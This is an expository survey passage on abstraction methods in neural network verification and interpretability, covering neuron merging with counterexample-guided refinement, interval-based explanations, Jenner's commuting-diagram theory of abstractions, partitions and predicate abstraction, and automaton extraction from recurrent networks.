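Probabilistic abstract interpretation describes the average case, whereas bounds describe the worst case, however rare it is. A concrete state is a probability distribution over activations, and the abstraction A is a linear map that adds up the probability in each of a few classes, such as negative, zero and positive. In place of a Galois connection, the theory pairs A with its Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse G. A has no exact inverse because it merges values, and G is the closest substitute. Here G spreads the probability of each class evenly over its members. The abstract step for a layer f is A′∘f∘G, where A′ classifies the layer's outputs.

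Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, work through a layer whose two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with each input drawn uniformly from the integers −3 to 3. The sum is zero or less for 28 of the 49 input pairs and positive for the other 21, so both neurons are 0 with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7. Boxes would give only the range [0, 6] for each neuron.

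Zhang and Wiklicky state, without proof, that the abstract step for two functions in sequence is the sequence of their abstract steps. This does not hold in general. If "positive" is spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, applying min(x, 1) and then x − 1 takes every value to 1 and then to 0, so the result is zero with probability 1. If the abstract steps are taken separately, the first returns "positive", G spreads this over 1, 2 and 3 again, and subtracting 1 gives zero with probability 1/3 and "positive" with probability 2/3. These probabilities are wrong because applying G∘A between the steps loses information. γ∘α also loses information in the classical theory, but the result there would still be sound.

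A companion paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026), groups inputs into clusters and represents each cluster by its centroid, or average point, and a probability. The abstract step runs the real layer on the centroid. In the running example, with x spread evenly over [−1, 1], a single cluster has its centroid at 0, which the network maps to 0, although the average of |x| is ½. Two clusters, one on each side of 0, have centroids at −½ and ½ and give the right average. Refinement helps here too, but the method does not detect when a cluster straddles a bend and needs splitting. Zhang and Wiklicky illustrate the method on small constructed cases, so its accuracy on trained networks is an open question.

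### Bounds without meanings

Boxes and zonotopes have a clear concretisation because each stands for an explicit set of activation vectors, but they don't give neurons the meanings that a program's variables have. A proof may establish that neuron 212 stays between 0 and 0.5 for every permitted image without showing whether the neuron responds to wheels or to a patch of sky. For the same reason, analysts mostly verify properties of inputs and outputs. A condition such as "within 1/255 of this image in every pixel" is much easier to write down than "contains a car".

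A robustness proof can therefore succeed for reasons that have little to do with the task. Singh and colleagues describe a method, ProFIt, that breaks a proof into the bounds on individual neurons, keeps those that matter most to the conclusion, and shows which parts of the image they depend on. In ordinarily trained networks, the important bounds often depended on image features that people would consider irrelevant. Networks from certified training avoided those features but also missed some meaningful ones. The soundness theorem covers only the bounds, which are interpreted afterwards by inspection.

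## Merging neurons and splitting them again

Boxes and zonotopes simplify the sets of activations that pass through a network but leave the network unchanged. An analyst can also simplify the network itself by merging several neurons into one. The smaller network is usually quicker to verify. For this to work, a proof about the smaller network must also hold for the original, and the analyst needs a way to undo some of the merging when the smaller network is too imprecise to prove the property.

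### Counterexample-guided refinement

The recovery procedure, known as CEGAR, comes from hardware and software verification. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented it in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) and tried it on test cases including a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells). For a network N and the claim that its output never exceeds c, CEGAR runs the following loop.

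1. Abstract: build a smaller network N̄ whose output is never below N's.
2. Check: ask a verifier whether N̄ can exceed c on any permitted input. If it cannot, neither can N, and the claim holds.
3. Test: if the verifier finds an input on which N̄ exceeds c, run N on it. If N exceeds c too, the claim is false.
4. Refine: if N does not exceed c, the counterexample is spurious, meaning that only the abstraction allows it. Split some of the merged neurons and return to step 2.

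After the first step, the loop only splits neurons, so it must end by the time N̄ equals N again, provided the verifier finishes on each query.

### Merging so that the output can only rise

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) gives rules for merging and splitting neurons in ReLU networks with a single output. Adding a few neurons can convert many claims about several outputs into this form. Not every pair of neurons can be merged safely, because the smaller network's output must never be lower than the original's. The smaller network must therefore overestimate neurons that push the output up and underestimate neurons that push it down, but a neuron in a trained network often does both.

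Elboher and colleagues therefore rewrite the network first. They split each neuron that has both positive and negative outgoing weights into two copies, one keeping the positive weights ("pos") and the other the negative weights ("neg"). Then, working back from the output, they split the copies again where necessary, so that increasing a neuron's value can only raise the output ("inc") or only lower it ("dec"). All copies keep the original incoming weights and compute the same value, so the network's output is unchanged, but a hidden layer may become four times as large.

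Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they share both labels. An inc pair becomes one neuron whose incoming weight from each neuron in the previous layer is the larger of the pair's two weights, and whose outgoing weight to each neuron in the next layer is the sum of the pair's. A dec pair merges the same way, except that the new neuron takes the smaller incoming weight. The merged inc neuron is at least as active as either original, and its summed outgoing weights apply that activity once for each neuron it replaces. After either kind of merge, N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x.

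Take x in [0, 1] and the network

N(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(0.5x).

Each term equals x, so N(x) = 2x, which is at most 2. Both neurons have positive outgoing weights and feed the output directly, so both are pos and inc. The merged neuron has incoming weight max(1, 0.5) = 1 and outgoing weight 1 + 2 = 3, which gives

N̄(x) = 3·ReLU(x).

Suppose the claim is that the output is at most 2.5. The verifier finds that N̄(1) = 3, but N(1) = 2, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the merged neuron restores N, and the verifier can then prove the claim. The merged network would have been enough to prove that the output is at most 3.5.

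A spurious counterexample is no evidence that the claim is true. For the false claim that the output is at most 1.5, the verifier might return x = 0.6, where N̄ gives 1.8 but N gives only 1.2. The loop would then refine N̄ and find a real counterexample, such as x = 1, in the next round.

The inequality N̄ ≥ N also requires the merged neuron's inputs to be non-negative, because a larger weight gives a larger product only then. ReLU outputs are non-negative, but a network's inputs may not be. For example, merging ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−2x), each with outgoing weight 1, gives 2·ReLU(−x), which is 2 at x = −1, while the original sum is 3. If the inputs have a known lower bound, an analyst can avoid the problem by shifting them to be non-negative and compensating in the biases, the constants added in each layer.

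The concretisation of a merged inc neuron with value v is the set of all combinations of original values that are each no greater than v. The merged network N̄ depends only on how the neurons are grouped, not on the order of the merges. Splitting a group gives a network N̄′ with N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x), where N is the original network, so the groupings form a family of abstractions. Merges in different layers also compose, since each one can only raise the output.

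### Which neurons to merge, and which to split

Merging until no two neurons in a layer share both labels leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer. A more cautious strategy merges the pairs with the most similar incoming weights and stops when the claim fails on one of a set of sample inputs. In tests by Elboher and colleagues, merging all the way was almost always faster, probably because the small networks took little time to check. The team had expected the opposite, because the cautious strategy should need fewer refinements.

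Their heuristic uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split off. For each original neuron, it multiplies the error in an incoming weight by the error in the neuron's value on the counterexample, and it splits off the neuron with the largest product. Suppose three neurons receive an input of 1 through weights 1, 4 and 2, and their other input is 0. Their values are 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron has weight 4 and value 4. The products are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the first neuron is split off and the other two stay merged.

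The tests used the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and the Marabou verifier, with a 20-hour limit per query. On 90 queries about properties specific to collision avoidance, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without. Among the queries that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The abstract networks that settled these queries had 385 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original networks, because the rewriting had first enlarged them.

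Merging cut the median time on 900 robustness queries from 15.07 seconds to 0.026 seconds, again counting only queries that both versions solved. But Marabou solved 893 of the 900 without merging and only 805 with it. Merging is therefore a risk on each query, because it saves a lot of time when a coarse network is enough but wastes rounds of refinement when it is not.

### Conditions for sound merging

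In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) asked which activation functions and abstract domains allow sound merging. They generalised a method that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal had devised for ReLU and intervals. Their abstract network replaces each weight matrix with an element of an abstract domain, such as intervals or octagons, and γ maps that element to a set of weight matrices. The abstract network represents every ordinary network whose weights lie in these sets, and its output at x is the set of all outputs those networks produce at x. The abstraction is sound if, for every x, this set contains the original network's output, though different inputs may need different weights to produce it.

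In the running example, the merged neuron has an incoming weight in [0.5, 1]. Its outgoing weight lies in [2, 4], because the merged neuron replaces two neurons and the original weights 1 and 2 are doubled to compensate. At x = 1 the possible outputs are [1, 4]. An incoming weight of 0.75 and an outgoing weight of 8/3 give the true output, 2. The upper bound of 4 is looser than the 3 from the rule of Elboher and colleagues, but this abstraction also gives a lower bound.

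The value 0.75 is the average of the two original activations, 1 and 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof always gives the merged neuron the average of the neurons it replaces, and this works if the activation function meets two conditions:

- It never returns a negative number.
- For any list of inputs, the average of its outputs is itself an output for some input between the smallest and the largest on the list. Every continuous function has this property.

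Leaky ReLU, which in this example halves negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, violates the first condition. Suppose two hidden neurons receive x and −x, and each feeds a separate output with weight 1. At x = 1 the outputs are 1 and −0.5. After merging, both outputs are multiples of a single number, with weights between 0 and 2, so they can't have opposite signs. A function that returns x if x ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise violates the second condition. With this function, the same two neurons return 1 and 0 at x = 1, and the function never takes their average, ½.

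Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that these failures are general. If an activation function returns both positive and negative numbers, or lacks the averaging property, merging is unsound for some network and some grouping, as long as the weight sets are at least as precise as intervals. The problem with negative outputs can be fixed if the activations on the inputs of interest never fall below some C. Adding |C| to them makes them non-negative, and one extra neuron per layer can cancel the shift. For tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, C is −1.

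### Replacing neurons with intervals

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) uses a different merging rule, from Ladner and Althoff (2023). A verifier first computes an interval that bounds each neuron's value over the inputs in question. The rule then deletes a group of neurons, multiplies their intervals by their outgoing weights, and adds the result to the biases of the next layer. These biases become intervals, so the abstract network returns a set of outputs for each input, in the simplest case one interval per class. Neurons that hardly vary, such as sigmoid neurons stuck near their maximum of 1, are good candidates for deletion. Since the rule needs only valid bounds, it is sound for any activation function, including those that fail Sotoudeh and Thakur's conditions.

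In the running example, ReLU(0.5x) lies in [0, 0.5] when x is in [0, 1]. Deleting that neuron gives x + [0, 1], and deleting both neurons gives [0, 2]. Even the coarser network is enough to prove that the output is at most 2.5, while 3·ReLU(x) is not. But its bounds hold only for x in [0, 1], whereas 3·ReLU(x) is an upper bound for every x, so interval merging has to start again when the set of inputs changes.

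Bassan and colleagues measure the size of an abstract network by its reduction rate ρ, which, despite its name, is the share of neurons kept. The original network has ρ = 1. They prove that any abstract network f′ has a refinement f″ with a higher ρ such that, for every input x in the query,

f(x) ∈ f″(x) ⊂ f′(x).

At x = 0.5 in the example, the original output is 1, deleting one neuron gives [0.5, 1.5], and deleting both gives [0, 2]. These sets are nested because f″ deletes only neurons that f′ also deletes, so refinement replaces intervals with values inside them. If the analyst chose which neurons to delete afresh at each rate, every output set would still contain f(x), but the sets might not be nested.

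### Provably sufficient explanations

These networks are used to explain individual predictions. A set S of input features, such as pixels, is a sufficient explanation if the network's prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed and all the others vary by up to a chosen radius ε. It is minimal if removing any one feature from S would break this guarantee. The standard search starts with all features in S and tries to remove them one at a time, with a verification query for each, so a 28 × 28 image of a digit needs 784 queries.

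*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes between minimal explanations, from which nothing can be removed, and the smallest explanations, which have the fewest features possible. The order of the search determines which minimal explanation it finds. In one of Bassan and colleagues' tests on digits, starting with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive left 153 pixels on average, while going through the image in order left 231.

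On an abstract network, S is sufficient if the lower bound for the predicted class is at least as high as the upper bound for every other class. The original outputs lie within these bounds, so S is then sufficient for the original network too. Because the output sets are nested, S also stays sufficient on every refinement. The converse fails, as Bassan and colleagues show with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes. (They simplify the merging rule for this illustration.)

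| Fixed features | Network | Predicted class | Other class | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | three hidden neurons merged | [31, 59] | [12, 28] | yes |
| 3 | three hidden neurons merged | [17, 59] | [4, 28] | not shown |
| 3 | two hidden neurons merged | [37, 55] | [8, 22] | yes |

The full algorithm runs a CEGAR loop for each pixel. It starts with ρ at 10% and checks whether the pixel can be removed from S. It removes the pixel if the verifier proves that it can, and keeps the pixel if the verifier finds a counterexample that also changes the original network's answer. Otherwise it raises ρ by 10 percentage points and repeats the check. Later pixels start from the rate that last succeeded. The algorithm produces the same explanation as the standard search if the verifier can settle the hardest queries on the original network.

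Bassan and colleagues tested the method with the zonotope-based verifier CORA on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the other two are small convolutional networks. Anchors and SIS, the methods in the last two rows, choose pixels by sampling and provide no formal guarantees.

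| | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Mean time, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for the next two rows | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Mean pixels left, original network | 409 of 784 | 449 of 1,024 | 502 of 1,024 |
| Mean pixels left, with merging | 204 of 784 | 308 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |
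| Anchors: explanations that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: explanations that were sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The explanations are smaller because of the time limit, since both searches would reach the same set if they ran to the end. Their sizes also vary widely from image to image, with a standard deviation of 234 pixels for the traffic signs. Merging saves time because queries on the coarser networks are faster, and those networks settled most pixels. A traffic-sign query took 1.9 seconds on average at ρ = 10% and 15.7 seconds at 90%. No fixed rate did as well on the digits, where the explanations had 507 pixels at 10%, 286 at 50% and 373 at 90%. On safeNLP, the small language benchmark from the verification competition, merging cut the time only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, because that network has few nonlinear neurons.

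*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on search order. It uses linear bounds to discard irrelevant features, then estimates how far the resulting explanation can be from a truly minimal one. It reports smaller explanations and shorter run times than VERIX+, an earlier verification-based method, on medium-sized and large networks.

### Whether merged neurons have meanings

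Elboher and colleagues group neurons by their effect on the output. In a network that scores images for "car", a neuron that responds to wheels can merge with one that responds to road surface if both raise the score. Every network has such groups, whatever its neurons respond to, so naming this one "evidence for a car" would not describe what its neurons respond to. The rewriting step makes the groups depend even less on what neurons respond to, since it can put copies of one neuron, with identical activations, into different groups.

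The merged neuron also need not behave like any of the neurons it replaces. If one neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and the other ReLU(x₂), taking the larger weight for each input gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂). An upper bound on both neurons has to respond to both inputs, as this one does, but that makes it an inaccurate description of either neuron.

*DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons whose activations are nearly equal across a dataset and keeps one of them as the representative. Neurons grouped this way are more likely to respond to the same thing. However, similarity on the dataset does not bound their difference on other inputs, so a proof about the smaller network needs a separate argument before it applies to the original.

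Interval merging chooses neurons by their ranges around a single image, and the choice can change from one query to the next, so the deleted neurons don't form a stable part of the network that a person could name. The original network is the same at every rate, and only the precision of the bounds changes. If a pixel is in the explanation at 10% and gone at 50%, it never needed to be fixed, but the coarser analysis failed to prove this. The explanations at successive rates therefore show how hard each pixel was to rule out, although Bassan and colleagues suggest that they offer a fine-grained interpretation of a prediction.

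The final explanation for an image consists of pixels, which a person can point to. For traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in the explanations fell within the area that human annotators had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. However, the explanation depends on ε. On the digits, the average explanation shrank from 219 pixels at a radius of 0.012 to 59 at 0.007, and if the network is robust at the chosen radius, the empty set is a sufficient explanation. The pixels in S are the ones that must stay fixed to protect the answer from small disturbances, not necessarily the ones the network based its answer on. On safeNLP, the explanations contain about seven coordinates of a sentence vector, and no single coordinate corresponds to a word.

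## Grouping a computation's states into classes

An analyst can merge neurons to get a smaller network, or keep every neuron and sort the network's states into classes. The description then records only the class of the current state. In *Research agenda* (2023), Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, made such classes the basis for a general theory of abstractions of computations. He hoped such a theory would specify all the abstractions of a given network and show which are useful, so that an algorithm could search for them. A useful abstraction would not have to be easy for a person to understand, since an automatic verifier might be its only user.

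### The commuting diagram

Jenner describes a computation as a set of memory states and a function f that takes each state to the next, plus rules for encoding an input, stopping and decoding an output. An abstraction is a function α from memory states to abstract states. Many such functions have nothing to do with how the computation works, so Jenner also requires an abstract step F# that makes this diagram commute:

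```
  s    ─── f ───▶   f(s)
  │                  │
  α                  α
  ▼                  ▼
 α(s)  ─── F# ──▶  α(f(s))
```

The diagram commutes if both routes from s to the lower right corner give the same result, meaning α(f(s)) = F#(α(s)) for every state s. This is completeness for single states, and it requires states in the same class to have successors in the same class. When it holds, the analyst can find F# of a class by running f on any member. Once α has classified the starting state, applying F# repeatedly gives the right class after any number of steps, without tracking the concrete state.

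In *Autonomous Physical Computation*, Dehghani (2026) uses the same condition to decide when a physical system, such as a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath, carries out a computation. Dehghani requires the equation to hold only on a chosen region of states. This restriction also makes sense for a neural network, which may never reach most of its possible activation vectors.

### A six-state counter

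A small example shows how restrictive the condition is. A counter holds a number n from 0 to 5, and each step adds 1, except that 5 goes back to 0. Here are three ways to group its states.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Half | low | low | low | high | high | high |

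Parity commutes because every step swaps even and odd, including the step from 5 to 0. The remainder after division by 3 also commutes, since each step takes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0. Neither determines the state alone, but together they do. For example, 4 is the only even state with remainder 1.

The division into halves does not commute, because 0 and 1 have low successors while 2 has a high one. Splitting the classes can repair this:

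1. Separate 2 from 0 and 1, and separate 5 from 3 and 4. The classes are now {0, 1}, {2}, {3, 4} and {5}.
2. The successor of 0 is in {0, 1} but the successor of 1 is in {2}, so split {0, 1}. Split {3, 4} for the same reason.

Every state is now in a class of its own, and the abstraction no longer simplifies anything.

Of the 203 ways to group six states, only four commute for this counter. Suppose a commuting grouping puts two states that differ by d in the same class. Their successors must also share a class, and so must the successors of those, so any two states that differ by d share a class. The classes must therefore consist of states with the same remainder after division by 1, 2, 3 or 6. Division by 1 puts all the states in one class, and division by 6 gives each state its own.

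### Ruling out useless abstractions

The two extreme groupings, which keep either everything (so F# equals f) or nothing, commute for every computation. To exclude them, Jenner also requires the abstraction to be minimal under some measure of size or complexity and to help predict the aspects of the output that the analyst cares about.

A natural way to compare abstractions by size is to call one smaller than another if an analyst could compute it from the other. In *ejenner's shortform*, a collection of short posts, Jenner showed that under this ordering there is always a unique smallest commuting abstraction that contains the required information. His general proof uses an operator that splits each class according to which classes its members' successors belong to, as in the repair of the halves. For an analyst who wants to know which half the counter is in, the smallest such abstraction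 is therefore the full state. Jenner had anticipated that requiring exactness might often lead back to the full computation.

If the analyst cares only about the final output, they can get the smallest abstraction by letting α map each state to the output that the computation will eventually produce from it. This predicted output never changes during a run, so F# can be the identity, and the diagram commutes. In an image classifier, for example, a layer's activations belong to the class "car" if the remaining layers map them to the output "car". This abstraction doesn't explain how those layers work, because computing α requires running them. Jenner concluded that α must be simple as well.

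One of his examples shows how a simple α makes the condition informative. A circuit computes the AND of many bits with a tree of gates, and α takes the AND of all the values that later gates still need. If every gate is an AND gate, this value stays the same throughout and equals the final output. If the tree contains a NOT gate, the value changes there for some inputs, and the diagram fails to commute. An α that ran the rest of the circuit would give the same answer on a tree of AND gates, but the diagram would then commute whatever the gates did.

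Jenner thinks an abstraction should reflect a network's internal workings even if people ultimately care about its behaviour. He hypothesises that approximating the internal structure of a complicated computation is the most tractable way to approximate its behaviour reliably across many inputs. He admits that he has little support for this beyond intuition and some examples.

### Leaks, time steps and encodings

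In practice, most abstractions are leaky, meaning they commute only approximately. Jenner expects that handling them will require both a probability distribution over inputs or states and abstract steps that return probabilities. The halves of the counter show why this is difficult. If n is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, it stays low after one step with probability 2/3. So suppose the abstract step keeps the current half with probability 2/3 and otherwise switches. After three steps, the abstract counter is low with probability 14/27, but the real counter is certain to be high. As in Zhang and Wiklicky's probabilistic analysis, the error arises because each abstract step spreads the probability evenly over a class again.

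The framework also matches each concrete step with exactly one abstract step. A program that simulates another machine may need many steps for each step of that machine, so the simulated machine doesn't fit the framework, even though it is a natural abstraction of the program. The division of the counter into low and high halves doesn't fit for the same reason. If three steps count as one, each step adds 3 and always swaps low and high, so the division commutes. In reply to a comment, Jenner suggested letting the abstraction specify when α applies.

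He is optimistic that moderate extensions can deal with both problems. He is less sure about encoding. The framework can reduce the detail in a network, but it does not put what remains into a form people can easily read. That may need a separate solution.

One commenter objected that leaky abstractions should be the main subject, because nearly all abstractions leak, and said that a safety result requiring commuting diagrams is probably missing 90% of the work. Jenner agreed that almost no abstraction used on neural networks would commute exactly, but thought the exact case was a reasonable place to start if its lessons carried over to leaky abstractions. Those lessons may not always carry over. For the halves, the exact theory shows that the diagram does not commute, but not how fast the errors grow.

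### What became of the agenda

Jenner published the agenda after about two months of work, with no theorems or experiments. He soon turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, one of the applications he had proposed. In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) describes the method's aim as flagging outputs that an AI system produces for unusual reasons, without requiring people to understand those reasons. The post is part of a series, *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, which also proposes experiments.

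Jenner later listed doing purely conceptual work without collaborators or good mentors among his research mistakes. He had come to think that such work needs strong collaborators, experimental feedback or long experience. He did not give up on defining good explanations formally. In another post, he suggested that AI systems might struggle to invent the right definitions but could safely search for interpretations that satisfy them. Automatic search had also been the agenda's goal.

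### Subsets and quotients

*Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, which Jenner wrote before the agenda, distinguishes two ways of simplifying a network. A researcher can explain part of the network in full, which Jenner calls a subset, or describe all of it roughly, which Jenner calls a quotient. In mathematics, a quotient of a set is the collection of classes that some grouping of its elements produces. An example of a subset is the circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An example of a quotient is the account of image classifiers in which early layers detect curves and later layers combine them into more complicated shapes.

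Jenner thought that most interpretability research dealt with subsets and wanted more work on quotients. He expected the two approaches to complement each other. A rough map of a network's modules would show which parts deserve close study, and researchers could test the map by examining a few neurons in detail.

Keeping only some of a computation's variables also produces a quotient of its states, because states that agree on those variables fall into the same class. Suppose the counter stores n as three bits, so that 5 is 101. Keeping only the last bit gives parity, which commutes. Keeping only the middle bit does not commute, because 000 and 001 have the same middle bit but their successors, 001 and 010, do not. The next middle bit depends on the last bit, which the abstraction drops. Researchers who isolate a circuit in a neural network face the same problem when the circuit needs values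 from outside it. They fill in zeros or activations recorded on other inputs, which is called ablation. Jenner thinks recorded activations are generally the better choice.

### Partitions as abstract domains

A partition divides the states into classes that don't overlap and together cover every state. The concretisation γ of a class is its preimage, the set of all states that α maps to it. For the counter, γ(even) = {0, 2, 4}.

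One partition refines another if each of its classes lies inside a class of the other. Under this ordering, the partitions of a set form a lattice, meaning that any two have a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening. The classes of the common refinement are the nonempty intersections of a class from one partition with a class from the other. For the states 0 to 5, partitioned by parity and by remainder after division by 3, the common refinement puts each state in its own class. The finest common coarsening puts all six in one class, since 0 shares a class with 2 and 4 under parity and with 3 under the remainder, and 3 shares a class with 1 and 5 under parity.

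If two partitions commute with the same step, their common refinement and common coarsening do too. A feed-forward network needs one partition per layer, because each layer has its own set of states. If the diagram commutes between each pair of neighbouring layers, applying the abstract steps in sequence gives the correct class at the output.

A partition also provides the descriptions of sets that abstract interpretation requires. These descriptions are the unions of its classes, and α maps a set of states to the union of the classes that contain them. Parity has four descriptions: the empty set, the even states, the odd states and all states. For example, α({0, 4}) is the even states, while α({0, 1}) is all states. The eight signs are the unions of the classes negative, zero and positive. If the diagram commutes for single states, the abstract step is also complete for sets, because the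 analyst can apply it to each class separately.

### Overlapping descriptions

A commenter on Jenner's shortform objected that a partition gives each state exactly one description. In many settings, a state has several descriptions of different precision. The number 3, for example, lies in the intervals [3, 3], [2, 4] and [0, 5]. Jenner replied that the ordered set of all partitions also contains finer and coarser descriptions, so the disagreement might mainly be about what counts as one abstraction. He added that he might be missing a difference and still had to read up on abstract interpretation.

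His reply works for nested descriptions. The intervals [3, 3], [2, 4] and [0, 5] can be classes in three successively coarser partitions. But [0, 2] and [1, 3] overlap without either containing the other, so no partition can have both as classes. A finer partition can express both as unions of smaller classes, but it also adds other descriptions, because the sets a partition expresses are closed under union and complement as well as intersection. An abstract domain need only be closed under intersection.

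The difference affects what an analysis can prove. Suppose the counter starts at 0, 1 or 2, and an analyst wants to know where it can be after three steps. Interval analysis gives

[0, 2] → [1, 3] → [2, 4] → [3, 5],

which is exact at every step. With the division into halves, a sound step must send "low" to "low or high", so the analysis has lost all information after one step. A partition that can express all four intervals must separate all six states, because no two states belong to the same selection of these intervals. Such a partition can express all 64 sets of states, so it simplifies nothing. The interval domain has only 22 descriptions, including the empty set, and still simplifies, for example by replacing {0, 5} with [0, 5].

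Intervals are not always better, because they cannot express "even" and they lose precision when the counter returns to 0. From [4, 5] the counter goes to 5 or 0, and the smallest interval containing both is [0, 5].

*Generalized Strong Preservation* shows that partitions are particular abstract domains, and that the lattice of partitions is an abstraction of the lattice of all abstract domains. A domain is turned into a partition by putting two states in the same class if no description in the domain separates them. This loses information, because different domains can give the same partition. The interval domain and the domain of all 64 sets both put each of the six states in its own class. The five signs of Cousot and Cousot yield the same three classes as the eight signs, although only the eight can express "nonzero".

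The commenter was therefore right that partitions leave out some useful abstractions, and collecting all partitions does not recover them. Jenner defended partitions as right for his purpose, which was mostly to discard unimportant detail. Partitions that commute are also practical, because each class has a single successor and the abstract computation is an ordinary program. *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm* extends a standard class-splitting algorithm to abstract domains other than partitions.

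### Predicate abstraction

In predicate abstraction, which the same commenter recommended to Jenner, the analyst defines a partition by choosing yes/no questions about the state. Two states are in the same class if every question has the same answer for both, so k questions produce at most 2ᵏ classes. In *Predicate Abstraction for Program Verification*, Jhala, Podelski and Rybalchenko present this method and counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) as the two concepts underlying their verification algorithms.

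For the counter, the questions "Is n even?" and "Is n below 3?" produce four classes.

| Even? | Below 3? | States | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |
| no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | 4 | 5 |
| no | no | 3, 5 | 4, 0 |

This partition does not commute, because 1 and 3 are in different classes, and so are 4 and 0. To remain sound, the abstract step from a class must allow every class that some member can reach in one step. The abstract counter can therefore follow sequences of classes that the real one cannot.

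Suppose we want to check that a counter starting at 0 is still below 3 after one step. The abstract counter starts in the class {0, 2}, which can lead to {3, 5}, so the claim seems false. This is a false alarm, because only 2 leads to {3, 5}. CEGAR then adds a question that separates 0 from 2, such as "Is n equal to 2?" This puts 0 in its own class, which leads only to {1}, so the claim holds.

The three questions have eight combinations of answers, but only five describe any state, because 2 is even and below 3. Clarke and colleagues build such logical relationships into the abstraction function instead of treating the answers as independent. *Making Predicate Abstraction Efficient* (2003) points out that similar false alarms tend to produce closely related questions, some of which are redundant. For example, "Is n + 2 even?" always has the same answer as "Is n even?"

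CEGAR stops once it has settled the claim, so its final partition may not make the diagram commute. In the example, the states in {3, 5} still lead to two different classes, but this doesn't matter for a claim about the first step from 0. Splitting until the diagram commuted would have produced six classes of one state each.

In a neural network, a threshold on a probe's output is a yes/no test that sorts activation vectors into two classes. A threshold on a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as lists of features, does the same. Twenty such tests can divide a layer's activation vectors into more than a million classes. The concretisation of each class is the set of vectors that produce its combination of test results. The abstraction need not commute with the next layer, which may send two vectors in the same class to different classes.

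## State machines extracted from recurrent networks and transformers

Researchers grouped the states of trained networks into classes long before Jenner proposed a theory of it. Much of this work used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, an RNN computes a new state vector from the old one and the symbol. A classifier then accepts or rejects the string based on the last vector. A deterministic finite automaton also accepts or rejects strings, using a finite set of states, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a list of accepting states. If regions of an RNN's state space correspond to the states of an automaton, the automaton is a readable description of the network.

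Early methods fixed the regions of the state space in advance. In 1996 Omlin and Giles cut each dimension into equal intervals, and others used k-means, which groups nearby vectors into k clusters. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead used the network's outputs to place the boundaries.

### Learning an automaton from queries

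Their method builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher that can answer two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the target language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the teacher must return a counterexample, a string the automaton misclassifies. In their method, the teacher is the trained RNN.

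Suppose an RNN has learned to accept strings of a's and b's that never contain "aa". L* keeps a table with a row for each string and a column for each ending, and fills the cells with membership queries. At first the only ending is the empty one. The network accepts the empty string, "a" and "b", so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every string. The string "aa" is a counterexample, so L* adds the ending "a", and the table then has three different rows.

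| String so far | Add nothing | Add "a" |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept |
| a | accept | reject |
| aa | reject | reject |

Each row becomes a state, called q₀, q₁ or q₂. Other strings, such as "b" and "ab", repeat one of these rows, which gives the automaton its transitions. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far. If some finite automaton is correct and the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the smallest correct one in polynomial time.

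Running an RNN on a string answers a membership query, but equivalence queries are difficult because no one can run the network on every string.

### Comparing the automaton with a partition

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately by partitioning the RNN's state space. The regions become the states of a second automaton. To find each region's transitions, the algorithm takes only the first vector it finds there, runs the RNN on it with each symbol, and notes which regions the results fall in. It explores this automaton and the one from L* in parallel, pairing each region with the L* state that the same string reaches. Here is the example with a single region R.

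1. The empty string pairs R with q₀.
2. After "a", the RNN's vector is still in R, but the L* automaton has moved to q₁. R is now paired with two different states.
3. The algorithm looks for an ending that separates q₀ from q₁ and finds "a". According to L*, the network accepts "a" and rejects "aa". According to the partition, both strings get the same answer.
4. The algorithm runs both strings through the RNN. The RNN accepts "a" and rejects "aa", so the partition is wrong, and the algorithm splits R to separate the vector for the empty string from the vector for "a".

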